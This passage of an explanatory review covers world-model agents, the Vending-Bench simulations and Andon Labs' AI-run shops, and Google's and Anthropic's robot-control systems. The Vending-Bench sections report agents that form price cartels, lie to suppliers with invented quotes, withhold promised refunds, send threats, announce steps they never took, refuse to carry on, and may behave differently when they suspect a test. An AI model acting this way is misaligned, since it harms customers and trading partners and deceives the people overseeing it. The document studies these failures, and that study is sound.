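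DreamerV3 gets this kind of correction automatically, because it keeps playing the real game while it trains. If the actor learns to rely on a mistake in the world model, it will soon try the same thing in Minecraft, and the failure will become training data. Dreamer 4 can't correct itself in this way, so its developers used other safeguards:

- A penalty keeps the policy close to the way the human players behaved, where the world model has seen plenty of examples.
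- The world model doesn't learn from the extra recordings chosen because a player completed a task, which could have made it too optimistic.
- The part of the network that predicts the future can't see which task the agent is pursuing. Otherwise, it might predict a diamond just because the agent was looking for one.

These safeguards reduce the risk but can't reveal an error that the recordings don't cover. The developers suggest adding a small amount of real experience to correct the agent.

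V-JEPA 2-AC replans from a new picture after every action, which stops prediction errors from building up over a long sequence. Its planner considers only movements of up to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were rare in the training data and the predictions for them were less reliable. Neither measure helps if the model wrongly predicts the result of a small movement and that movement does damage before the next picture.

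Some researchers choose not to optimise inside a world model. *Dream to Remember* (2026) reports that one of the study's robot world models was not accurate enough to train a policy in. The researchers used it only to rehearse earlier tasks, in imagined sequences of fixed length. The policy learned new tasks in the benchmark environment itself, where its successes were real rather than predicted by the model.

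## Running a simulated shop for months: Vending-Bench and its real counterpart

No single decision in running a vending machine is hard. The owner orders snacks and drinks, sets prices, refills the machine and collects the cash. But this week's orders determine what is for sale next week, so one uncorrected mistake can slowly ruin the business.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates this job to test whether language models can stick to a sensible plan over a long run. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages and usually took five to ten hours of real time. The longest covered 222 simulated days.

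### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. The run ends if it can't pay the fee ten days in a row. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones.

A language model chooses every action in a simple loop, as in ReAct. It can search the web, send and read email, and check its bank balance and storeroom. For physical jobs, such as filling the machine or collecting cash, it must write instructions to a second AI agent, which stands in for a human helper or a robot. Each action moves the simulated clock forward five minutes to five hours. The agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a list of sales and any new email.

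To buy stock, the agent finds real wholesalers on the web and emails them, but the companies never see these emails. GPT-4o writes the replies using public information about each company, and the goods arrive a few days after an order.

A formula replaces the customers. For each product, GPT-4o sets a normal price, the usual daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales respond to a change in price. In simplified form,

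expected sales = usual sales × (1 − e × (price − normal price) / normal price) × other factors,

where e measures the response to price, and the other factors include the weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. Suppose a can of soda costs the agent $1, normally sells for $2 and usually sells eight times a day, and e = 1.5. A price of $2.50 is 25% above normal, so sales fall by 37.5%, to five cans. The profit is then $7.50 a day, compared with $8 at the normal price. The agent can't see the formula, but it can try a few prices and count the sales.

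The agent has no separate world model, so it must predict sales and deliveries from general knowledge and its own records. It sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history but can save older information in a scratchpad and two databases. No person helps during a run. If the agent writes text without using a tool, it receives an automatic message to continue. Its score is its final net worth, which is its cash plus any money still in the machine and the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

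### The first results

Each model had five runs. The models are long out of date, but the runs show how much one model's results can vary on the same task.

| Agent | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
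| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human on average, and in its best run it noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human had missed. But in at least one run it sold nothing. The human baseline is a single person who worked for five hours without having seen the task before, so it can't show how much people's results vary. That person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times they tried.

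Net worth also makes some runs look better than they were. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than the $500 it started with. In the run with the highest net worth, Sonnet kept ordering new products when the machine ran low, even though it had stock in its storeroom. An agent that gives up early loses little except the daily fee, so Sonnet's worst result, $476, was higher than the average for four other models.

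### A delivery that had not arrived yet

Most breakdowns began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on that morning the agent told its helper to fill the machine. Sometimes the goods didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported that they weren't in the storeroom. The agent then concluded that something had gone badly wrong and tried to fix it, when it only had to wait for the email announcing the delivery.

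In its shortest run, Sonnet never filled the machine, wrongly treated ten days without sales as failure, and announced that the business had closed. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime, and then refused to carry on. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom once, before the goods came, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. Its emails became more threatening until it demanded $30,926.50 with one second's notice.

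The worst o3-mini run also began with a misunderstood delivery. Later, the model started writing sentences such as "Advancing the simulation to the next day" without calling the tool that does this. It produced only text for about 1,300 messages, during which nothing in the shop changed.

Closed-loop execution didn't prevent these failures, because the agents misinterpreted the accurate feedback they received. Their messages about collapse then became part of the history they worked from, which may have made recovery harder, much as wrong earlier answers made models less accurate in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test. In one run, though, Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually inferred from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after it tried to restock, and it went back to selling.

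### Whether full memory caused the breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson compared the day on which each model's 30,000-token memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling. Across nine models, the correlation between the two was only 0.167, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would mean none. They concluded that a growing input could not be the only cause of the failures.

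The correlation is weak support for that conclusion because it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days on average, but its memory took 111 days to fill. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even the higher figure wouldn't prove that memory was the cause, since a model that writes less per simulated day will take longer to fill its memory and may also get through more days before anything goes wrong.

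The timing is better evidence that the breakdowns didn't simply begin when the memory was full. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Haiku stopped 24 days before, when it could still see its whole history. Long inputs may still have contributed, because GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

### A harder year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version that lasts a simulated year, or 3,000–6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the deal, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. Its score is now its bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock doesn't count and scores from the two versions aren't comparable.

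The table gives results for selected models as of late September 2026, averaged over five or six runs. The last two columns come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A dash means the post doesn't cover it.

| Model | Average final balance | Lied to suppliers | Joined price cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | no | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes | no |
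| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes | no |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | no | – |

The best models no longer fail partway through a long run. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Newer models don't always do better; Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5. Model fees vary more than scores do. A simulated year costs $810 with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol.

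Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, four times Astra's balance. That figure is a calculation, so it is weaker evidence of how people would perform than actual human runs would be.

### Cartels and invented quotes

The instructions in Vending-Bench 2 make the final balance the only measure of success. They tell the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise that balance (Manthorpe, 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Some of the stronger models have followed this instruction literally.

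Andon Labs also runs an Arena version, in which several agents have machines at the same location and can trade with each other. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel there, and bottled water went up to $3. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar but didn't pay it, on the grounds that "every dollar matters".

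Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. The model paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across the six games.

Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

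To separate lies from mistakes, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule probably misses some lies, but it makes the reports of lying more convincing.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest balance and never lied, so the results don't show that a high score requires misconduct. There may still be a trade-off between good conduct and profit within the Claude family. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels than earlier models, showed none of their deceptive behaviour and made much less money. But Opus 4.8 differs from those models in many ways, so its lower score may have nothing to do with honesty. A better test would run one model twice, once with an added instruction to obey the law and tell the truth.

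The agents may also have known that the shop wasn't real. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 worked out that it was in a simulation. If so, inventing a quote was closer to bluffing in a game than to deceiving a person, and the model might behave better in a real shop. Awareness of being tested could also explain some good behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes GPT-6 Astra as highly aware of evaluations, even when it doesn't mention them, so its honesty in Vending-Bench may partly reflect a suspicion that it was being tested.

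### Claude runs a real shop

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* covers the first month or so. Willison's *Project Vend* explains that the agent, named Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the office messaging system. People did the physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* notes that the company's agents can ask Andon Labs staff to restock a machine for a fee.

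Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". The company blamed some failures on the set-up and expected better models to fix others.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* appeared in December 2025. AllMind's *Project Vend*, a summary of that report, says the shop got newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5), a customer database, a view of the stock, and better web search. Two more agents joined, one as chief executive and one to design merchandise, and the business expanded to three locations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable, though customers could still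 manipulate it and it still made legal mistakes.

The Decoder credits software improvements and "more bureaucracy". The clearest evidence that bureaucracy helped is that discounts fell by about 80% after the chief executive arrived, a figure CalcSnippets attributes to Anthropic. But the models and tools changed over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the profit came from each change. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools, and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, would have helped to separate their effects. In simulation, a better model can make a large difference by itself. With the same tools on Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.3 averaged $35 and Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537.

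Adding an AI chief executive also doesn't guarantee that a shop can withstand determined customers. In December 2025, two Claude agents, one acting as chief executive, ran a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, starting with $1,000. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), journalists talked the AI into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

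### From a machine to a whole shop

Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by Luna, a Claude-based agent. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. The shop has a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. If Luna has to pay the rent from the $100,000, the money would cover about 13 months without sales, not counting wages and stock.

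Luna found suppliers and chose a plausible range of products. But Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports missing price tags, scheduling errors and repeated over-ordering of candles. Luna also told callers that it had ordered tea from a particular supplier, although the shop doesn't sell tea. By September, an SFGate reporter had found the shop without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

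A Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona, had a better start. PYMNTS reported this in *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), only two weeks after the experiment began, when many customers may have come out of curiosity. One visit to a quiet shop and two good weeks in a café are weak evidence of how well these agents run a business.

### What a simulated balance can predict

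The simulation's main advantage is that researchers can repeat it. They can start ten models with the same $500 and run each for the same simulated year, but nobody can rerun Luna's first six months with a different model.

Failures in the simulation probably predict real failures better than successes predict real profits. An agent that can't wait a few hours for a simulated delivery will probably struggle with a real one. But an agent that makes $15,000 in the simulation has dealt mostly with customers who respond to price, weather and selection. Real customers at Anthropic and The Wall Street Journal kept trying to persuade the agent to give up its money, and that did more damage than any pricing error. Andon Labs included refund demands and dishonest suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 because of what it learned from its real machines, but the benchmark can only include problems that someone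 has thought of.

The simulation may also make dishonesty look more profitable than it is. The supplier who matched Opus 5.5's invented price was simulated, whereas a real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or stop dealing with the shop. Real businesses that form a cartel could also be taken to court.

A final balance also reveals little about why an agent did well or badly. *AutoVend* (2026) criticizes earlier shop benchmarks for this and instead measures performance at individual sites, including how well the agent does the work there. Real shops need the same kind of breakdown. Andon Market could be losing money because of its candles, its rent or its location, and only the candles would clearly be Luna's fault.

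## A planner above a motor controller: Google's Gemini Robotics

The shop agents depended on people to fill the machines. A robot doing that job needs software that turns "put the soda in the top row" into movements of an arm and a gripper, and adjusts them as the cans move. In one common design, an orchestrator model decides on the steps and checks whether each one has worked, while a controller model below it moves the motors. Google's Gemini Robotics models use this design, and the company has published figures on where it fails.

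### SayCan: useful steps and possible steps

In 2022, language models had plenty of general knowledge about household jobs but no information about the room a robot was standing in. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google tried to supply it with a system called SayCan, which gave a robot a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. A language model scored how well each skill's description fitted as the next step. A separate learned function used the camera image to estimate the chance that the skill would work in the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers and chose the skill with the highest product:

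score(skill) = p(useful next step | request, steps so far) × p(skill works | current state).

Suppose someone asks for help with a spill and there is no sponge in view. With made-up numbers, the choice might look like this:

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance that it works here | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

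SayCan sends the robot to find a sponge, whereas the language model alone would have had the robot try to pick up one it couldn't reach. Once the sponge is in front of the robot, the two scores for picking it up might rise to 0.80 and 0.85, and their product, 0.68, would be the highest of any action.

SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of 101 requests in a mock kitchen and completed 74% of the requests, so planning errors caused more failures than movement errors. It also couldn't do anything outside its list of skills, and it had trouble recovering when a skill failed despite a high estimated chance of success.

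### How a model produces movement

Newer systems replace the fixed list with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A VLA is usually trained first on text and images from the internet, then on recordings of robots at work.

Google's RT-2, a VLA from 2023, generated movements in nearly the same way a language model generates text. It divided each part of a movement, such as the hand's shift left or right, into 256 levels and wrote the level numbers as tokens. If the hand could shift up to 5 centimetres either way in one step, each level would cover about 0.4 millimetres, and level 192 would mean a shift of about 2.5 centimetres to the right. A program converted the numbers into a movement, took a new picture and ran the model again, in a closed loop. Many later VLAs generate a short burst of movement at once,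 which is faster.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a VLA that controls three quite different robots with a single network: the two-armed tabletop robot ALOHA, a pair of Franka industrial arms, and Apptronik's humanoid Apollo. The training data covered thousands of tasks. Apollo could carry out some skills that appeared only in ALOHA's recordings, although its different body made this harder.

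A VLA can also do some planning. The 1.5 version can write short thoughts before it moves, such as "move the gripper to the left". These help it break up an instruction with several parts, and they clearly improved its progress on tasks such as sorting clothes by colour when switched on. But the VLA is a relatively small model that Google optimised mainly for movement. Deciding what to pack for a trip requires other abilities, such as looking up a weather forecast and remembering what is already in the suitcase. Google uses a larger vision-language model for those jobs, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for "embodied reasoning").

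### Packing for London

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* uses the suitcase to explain how the two models work together. With the user's permission, the orchestrator reads the travel itinerary and a weather forecast. It then decides which clothes are appropriate and sends the VLA one instruction at a time. The request becomes more specific at each level:

| Level | Example | Produced by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Pack the suitcase for a trip to London | the user |
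| Step | Pack the rain jacket into the luggage | orchestrator |
| Segment lasting a few seconds | Pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe | VLA |
| Simple motion | Close the gripper | VLA |
| Movement | Numbers for the robot's joints | VLA |

To the orchestrator, the VLA is a tool, much as a search command was for the ReAct agent.

While the VLA works, the orchestrator judges from the camera images whether the step is complete. If it decides too early, it will tell the robot to close the suitcase with a sleeve hanging out, while a late decision wastes time or lets the robot undo its own work. Sometimes the orchestrator has to combine several camera views because no single one is good enough. When the researchers tested this ability in real time, they asked for a judgement five times a second and scored the latest answer available at each moment, so a slow model lost points for answers that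 were already out of date.

Either level can respond to a mistake. In one demonstration, the VLA controlled Apollo as it packed objects into a white bag. A water bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left. The VLA's next thinking step was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and it did so without a new instruction from the orchestrator. If the whole plan no longer makes sense, perhaps because the suitcase is full, the orchestrator can change the remaining steps.

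Unlike V-JEPA 2-AC, neither model searches through predicted camera views before acting. The system's expectations about what will happen come from knowledge stored in the two networks, and it relies on new images to correct those expectations.

### Eight long tasks

Google tested the combination on eight tasks, four with ALOHA and four with the Franka arms. Some required a web search, such as sorting trash or finding the food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy can't eat. In others, the robot had to remember where objects had been and put them back. A task with blocks and a drawer had nine separate steps. The researchers compared three configurations, all with the same VLA:

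- the VLA alone, with its thoughts switched on;
- the VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as orchestrator;
- the VLA with the embodied-reasoning model as orchestrator.

The VLA alone reached a progress score of at most 44% on any task. With the embodied-reasoning model above it, the score was often near 80%. On the more complex tasks, this was nearly double the score with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

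The comparison with the VLA alone exaggerates the value of a separate planner. Several tasks need information from the web, and only the configurations with an orchestrator could search for it. A person who wasn't allowed to look up the local recycling rules might also sort the trash badly. The comparison between the two orchestrators is fairer, because both had a capable language model above the same VLA. The researchers also classified the failures in these two configurations:

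| Type of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | Embodied-reasoning model as orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: a wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection: ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Action: the VLA doesn't complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between the totals, or almost three quarters. Action failures also fell, even though the VLA was the same. Clearer instructions may have been easier for the VLA to carry out, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

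With the better orchestrator, planning and action caused equal numbers of failures. A perfect orchestrator would still leave the 9% of failures in which the VLA got a sensible instruction but couldn't carry it out.

General knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference between the orchestrators. Across three tests of image understanding, science and coding, the embodied-reasoning model averaged 73.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 73.1%. But on tests that involve pointing to the right place in an image, the embodied-reasoning model averaged 52.6% and Flash 39.7%. A planner that misjudges which shelf is empty will write a bad plan even if its general knowledge is good. Google tested its own models on tasks it chose, though, so some of the advantage may come from how well the tasks suited the model.

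### Progress is not completion

A progress score gives partial credit, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that the robot finished the job eight times out of ten. According to the report's appendix, a robot told to pack the ingredients for a mushroom risotto gets 0.25 each for putting the mushrooms, the rice and the stock cubes in the basket, and another 0.25 for doing nothing unrelated. Taken literally, this rule would give 25% to a robot that never moved. A robot that left out only the stock cubes every time would average 75% without ever completing the task.

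In a different set of tests, on shorter tasks, the robot had to hang a belt on a hook. It scored 0.2 for grasping the belt, 0.8 for then moving towards the hook, 0.9 for trying to hang it, and 1 only if the belt ended up on the hook.

Partial credit helps researchers distinguish a robot that nearly succeeds from one that never reaches for the belt. The person who asked for the risotto ingredients cares more about full success, which the team reports separately in the appendix. The table classifying subtask failures gives a rough idea of how much the two measures can differ. With the better orchestrator, subtask failures totaled 22%. If every subtask succeeded 78% of the time, independently of the others, the robot would complete three in a row in 0.78³ = 47% of attempts and nine in a row in only 11%. Real subtasks aren't independent, and the robot can sometimes retry, so these are not estimates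 of Google's results, but they show that a system can make good progress on long tasks and still leave most of them unfinished.

### Does the planner have to be separate?

Google concluded from the eight tasks that capable robots need a strong reasoning model above a good controller. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, has had good results using one network for both planning and control. *π0.5* (2025) describes a VLA that first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it. The company tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, with tasks that could last 10 to 15 minutes.

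Physical Intelligence also tested other ways of choosing the subtasks. Its VLA did best when it chose its own, better than when GPT-4 or even a person chose them. A version that had learned from the same examples of subtasks, but produced movements without first writing a subtask down, came second. Apparently, the network that moved the arms had itself learned much of what was needed to decide what to do next.

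In both companies' tests, a general-purpose model was a poor planner for a robot. Google trained a better orchestrator, while Physical Intelligence trained its VLA to do the planning too. The tasks also differed, which helps reconcile the results. Tidying a kitchen takes much the same steps in every home, so a VLA can learn them from examples. Recordings of a robot arm don't include a particular city's recycling rules, so a model that can look them up has an advantage. A separate orchestrator is also easier to replace, since Google could swap Gemini 2.5 Flash for the embodied-reasoning model without retraining the VLA.

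Nobody has settled the matter by running both companies' systems on the same robot and tasks. Outside researchers would find this difficult because Google offers its orchestrator to the public but its VLA only to selected partners.

### Longer tasks and several robots

Google released the next generation on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the new orchestrator, ER 2, can plan tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The new VLA controls a humanoid's whole body instead of just its upper half. In one demonstration, Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up a watering can, carried it a few steps to some shelves and put it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. Parada, who leads Google DeepMind's robotics work, acknowledges that the robots still need to move faster.

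ER 2 can choose the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how developers list a robot's abilities as tools, including a VLA and any navigation commands, which ER 2 calls as needed. ER 2 can also coordinate different kinds of robot. Google has shown Apollo 2 and a two-armed Franka robot handing work to each other, which is useful when one can walk and the other has a steadier grip. The demonstration doesn't establish how often such a handover works.

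Hansen and Xu tested ER 2 with a real VLA, with a simulated one, and with a person moving the robot by remote control. ER 2 did better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in all three tests. The remote-control test is a good way to separate planning from action. A skilled person rarely drops an object, so most of the remaining failures should come from the orchestrator's instructions.

Knowing when a step is finished remains difficult. Google had ER 2 place video frames into five bands of progress, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. It chose the right band 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The test may be harsher than it sounds, because an answer of 40–60% counts as wrong even if the true figure is 61%. ER 2 did much better at finding when something happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of that size doesn't matter when a robot puts down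 a can, but a robot pouring coffee at 50 millilitres a second could spill nearly 50 millilitres.

The individual movements are often the weaker part. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists success rates that Google published for the new VLA, including these:

| Robot | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up objects from a table | 68.4% |
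| Apollo with Inspire hands | Pick up objects from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo with Sharpa hands | Close a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | Pick up and place objects | 74.2% |
| Franka Duo with grippers | Insert parts precisely | 89.6% |

Planning how to change a light bulb is easy: unscrew the old one, then screw in the new one. With success rates of 92% and 36% for the two steps, a robot that followed this plan and had one attempt at each step would succeed 33% of the time (0.92 × 0.36). If the orchestrator noticed each failure and ordered one retry of the failed step, the chance would rise to about 59%, assuming that attempts are independent and a failed attempt doesn't break the bulb.

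People still give the robots their tasks. Google designed ER 2 to ask for help when it is uncertain and to stop a robot if someone comes too close. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind also tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work.

### Sorting brackets at Mercedes-Benz

On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA with better dexterity and reliability. Google tested it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette. Google reports that success rates were 30–100% higher than with the earlier version, depending on the task, and that the robots worked 20–30% faster. A 100% increase means that the success rate doubled, for example from 40% to 80%. On its product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Google DeepMind claims "human-level dexterity", but a comparison with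 an earlier version can't establish that.

Apollo 2 robots worked on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), the robots took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Google reports a 96% success rate and calls the test a pilot.

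The robots used the same division of labour as the suitcase example. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), a reasoning model tracked the workflow while the VLA controlled the arms and hands, and the system could correct deviations without human help. Automating the job is meant to free technicians for more complex assembly.

A factory makes planning easier in some ways. The vehicle orders already determine which bracket goes where, so the orchestrator doesn't have to work out what someone wants or search the web. It mainly has to track its place in the sequence and detect gaps. The VLA also had a few weeks of additional training, and Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models improved considerably in that time. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how well the robot would do on its first day at an unfamiliar job.

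How good 96% is depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is a whole tray, someone has to fix one tray in 25. If it is a single bracket, and errors are independent, only about two in three trays of ten brackets would be entirely correct. In either case, a line that fills a thousand trays a day would produce at least 40 faulty ones.

Kanishka Rao of Google DeepMind said closing that gap will be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. One obstacle is that the model runs on cloud servers, so the robot responds to camera images with a delay. Google's smaller On-Device 2 model avoids this by running on the robot. Parada said developers also have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do a wide range of tasks. A factory that needs the same brackets sorted all year may be better off with a more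 specialized robot.

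## A general-purpose model put in charge of robots: Anthropic's control tests

Google trained its Gemini Robotics models to work with robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic instead connected ordinary chat models, which had no robotics training, to a range of robots, including a simulated arm, a simulated humanoid, and both simulated and real versions of the four-legged Unitree Go2. A model that seemed capable with one set of controls could seem incapable with another.

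Six of the twelve models were Anthropic's own. The researchers used the same prompts for every model and reported several results in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Claude. But Anthropic chose the tasks and the scoring, and it hadn't yet released the code when it published the results.

### Four ways to control a robot

| Interface | What the chat model produces | What moves the robot between the model's decisions |
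|---|---|---|
| Direct control | one low-level command at a time, such as a force or a small hand movement | nothing |
| Code | a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | the program |
| Training a controller | a reward, a neural network design and a training schedule | the newly trained network |
| Steering a pretrained controller | high-level commands, such as a walking speed | a network that somebody else trained |

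Balancing an upright pendulum, one of the study's simpler tasks, shows how the first two differ. Under direct control, the model reads the pendulum's angle, chooses a force, and repeats this for as long as the task lasts. With code, it could write a rule such as

torque = −20 × angle − 4 × rate of turning.

If the pendulum leans 0.1 radians to the right and is falling at 0.2 radians per second, this made-up rule gives −2.8, a push to the left. The program can apply the rule hundreds of times a second without calling the model again.

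Speed matters even more for legs, which need about 83 commands per second for real-time control, or one every 12 milliseconds. The chat models produced 0.2 to 0.4 per second when they answered without reasoning first, so the robot would fall before the second command arrived. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked. Their results for direct control of legs are estimates of what these models could do if they were 200 to 400 times faster. The simulator kept running for the arm, which has a fixed base and can't fall over.

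Training a controller avoids the speed problem, but the model has to turn the task into a reward. A robot rewarded only for the height of its body might learn to jump instead of stand. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the best controllers for the legged robots, with four hours for each attempt.

### Legs and arms under direct control

Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview could write programs that kept the simulated Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers counted as stable balance. When controlling the joints directly, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up. No model ever got the 29-joint humanoid up from the floor.

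The balancing results also depended on retries. The simulator returned the robot to its starting position after each attempt, and only a few models ever balanced it robustly on the first try. A real robot may be damaged when it falls, and somebody has to pick it up before the next attempt.

For the arm, the researchers used 40 kitchen-style tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of robot tests, such as putting a plate on the stove. The model sent seven numbers describing a movement of the hand and gripper, then received a new camera image and readings from the gripper's force sensors. Choosing a hand movement is much easier than setting the torque in every joint, but the models still completed only 0 to 5.5% of attempts. Mythos Preview did best, with 11 successes in 200.

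Opus 4.6 touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview but finished fewer tasks, because it made more mistakes and corrections.

The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red X that they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object was at that point and how far away it was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). A depth map of the whole scene also showed distances but made little difference. In many of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview apparently chose the right actions but couldn't locate the object precisely enough to carry them out.

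### A route fixed in advance

To test navigation, the researchers gave the models a pretrained walking controller for the simulated Go2. The model chose how fast the robot should move forwards, move sideways and turn, and the controller moved the legs. The eleven tasks included searching for a red ball, getting through a maze, and returning to the start after all the landmarks had disappeared. Mythos Preview had the highest overall score, 54 out of 100.

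In one task, the model worked without the camera, to separate planning from perception. It received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write every command before the robot moved, an open-loop plan like the ones Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for Blocksworld. Unlike in Blocksworld, where actions have exact results, the model had to judge how far a command would move the robot. If the robot turns 85° at the corner instead of 90°, it will be about 44 centimetres off course after another 5 metres.

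The models generally struggled on their first try, but all of them improved after a few practice runs in the same hallway. Mythos Preview did well after one run, while the Opus models needed several. Practice didn't help on a longer, harder course, which neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished, even after twenty practice runs.

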